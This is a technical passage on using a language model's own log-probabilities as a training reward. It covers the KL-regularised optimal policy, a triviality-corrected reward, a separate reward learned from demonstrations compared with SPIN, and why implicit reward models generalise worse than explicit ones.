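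A lower temperature may explain some of the improvement. In their experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty of η = 0.01 per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If the reward is the plain total, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power (1 + η)/η, which is 101. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 2¹⁰¹ times as likely, so the policy almost always produces the most probable response.

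This can help where there is one right answer. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious slip at each token, it gets through a 1,000-token solution without a slip only 37% of the time, and a lower temperature makes slips rarer. Training can also find a more probable response than greedy sampling, which always takes the most probable next token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that ten equally likely endings follow A but only one follows B. Greedy sampling starts with A and ends with a response of probability 0.06, while the trained policy would choose B and get a response of probability 0.4.

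The rest of any gain has to come from departures from the exact theory, such as the unequal token weights or how a network generalises from limited training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gain was 10.7 points on the Minerva benchmark and 1.4 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In a sample problem, the original model drifted into Python code and never finished, while the trained one gave a short correct solution. These results are consistent with the trained model making fewer slips. Comparing it with the original model at several sampling temperatures would help separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues tested both models only at 0.6.

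In open-ended writing, the most probable text isn't usually the best. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, trained models with log π itself as the reward, averaged over the tokens of each response. They prove that without regularisation the best policy for a single token always picks the most probable one, and they found that training pushed models towards formulaic text. A panel of language models picked out the best sentences in 10,000 samples, and the average reward was slightly lower for these sentences (−1.11) than for the others (−1.08).

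Their correction uses two versions of a model, π_b before fine-tuning on good examples and π_s after it. The new reward for a token is

log π_s + k(1 − π_s)ᵐ log(π_s/π_b)

where k and m are positive constants. The ratio favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and the factor before it switches the correction off for tokens that are nearly certain. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three writing tests, with language models as judges, and the average results of two other models on six maths benchmarks.

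| Training | Long-form writing | Heuristic text generation | Literature and arts | Maths, Qwen | Maths, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 83.1 | 85.8 | 63.1 | 44.1 | 30.9 |
| Then endogenous reward | 84.5 | 84.7 | 64.6 | 48.9 | 31.9 |
| Then corrected reward | 86.3 | 86.4 | 67.8 | 50.2 | 33.6 |

The plain endogenous reward improved the Qwen maths model by almost five points and the Llama model by only one. The correction helped in every column, but it doesn't remove the cause of the collapse. The single-token proof applies to any fixed reward, so the corrected reward also has an optimal policy that always picks a single token, though the correction changes which one.

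*Beyond Imitation* (2025) also scores tokens relative to a baseline, π_b. It drops the soft values because they cancel in an undiscounted total. A reward of log(π_s/π_b) is circular in the same way as before. With a penalty of 1 per unit of divergence from π_b, the best policy is π_b × (π_s/π_b) = π_s, the model that supplied the reward.

Log-probabilities can add information when they refer to text from outside the model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards based on the probability the model gives to a known correct answer after writing out its reasoning. The reward depends on whether the reasoning leads to the right answer rather than on how typical the reasoning is of the model. Using the probability itself as the reward gives almost no training signal when that probability starts near zero, which is a reason to use its logarithm.

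### Learning a separate reward from demonstrations

Instead of reading the reward from the model's logits, Zeng and colleagues train a second network to compute it. They treat a whole response as one action and alternate between two steps:

1. For each prompt, take an expert's response y from the dataset and generate a response y′ with the current model. Adjust the reward network to increase log(1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))), which raises the expert's reward relative to the model's.
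2. Train the model to maximise this reward, minus a charge for moving away from a reference model.

This resembles the usual way of training on human preferences, except that the expert's response always counts as the better one. The model's own responses show its habits. If the model apologises in every answer and the expert rarely does, the reward network can learn to penalise apologies, and the second step then trains the model to apologise less.

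With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, this approach would give the same policy as cloning. Any advantage over cloning depends on how the reward network generalises and on training on the model's own text.

Zeng and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained on UltraChat, a set of demonstration dialogues, and learned the reward from the same dialogues. They compared the result with SPIN, which uses the same pairs of expert and model responses but defines the reward in terms of the policy's log-probabilities. These are the scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions.

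| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned starting model | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Separate reward, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Separate reward, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

In the first round, both methods start from the same model and their exact solutions are the same, so the small difference between their results must come from approximation. The difference is much larger in the second round. The learned reward also ranked responses more accurately than the starting model's log-probability did on RewardBench, another collection of response pairs. This comparison also applies to the endogenous reward, because it ranks whole responses in the same order as the log-probability.

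*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) makes a similar comparison without learning a reward from pairs. A feature network turns each response into a list of numbers, its features, and training moves the average features of the model's responses closer to those of the reference response. A response can then score well without using the expert's exact words.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

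An *explicit reward model* uses one extra layer of weights to convert a language model's internal representation of a response into a score. An *implicit reward model* scores the response as β log(π/π_ref), where β is a constant and π_ref is usually the model before training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds, trained from the same six language models on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The table gives the percentage of new pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

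| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit models can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which counts against a common explanation for their weakness, that they have to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, because these are easy to check and hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't write a single correct route.

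They attribute the weakness to a dependence on particular tokens. The simplest case has responses of one token and fixed internal representations. The logit of token a is then u_a · h, where h represents the prompt and u_a is a list of weights belonging to that token. Training on a preference for "yes" over "no" increases

log π(yes) − log π(no) = (u_yes − u_no) · h

Training the implicit model on "yes" and "no" changes only the weights of those two words. If the test pair is "certainly" and "never", the difference between their logits doesn't change, so the implicit model learns nothing about which is better. Training an explicit model adjusts weights that apply to every response, so the reward for "certainly" also rises if its internal representation resembles that of "yes".

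With longer responses, training can make an implicit model worse than guessing on new wording. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, so training had taught them the opposite preference for the new wording.

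The evidence applies only indirectly to the endogenous reward, which involves no training on preference pairs. Both rewards depend on exact wording, since a paraphrase in rarer words has a lower log-probability even if its meaning is the same. But the third row of the table is an exception: implicit models trained on chat did better than explicit ones on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave open why.
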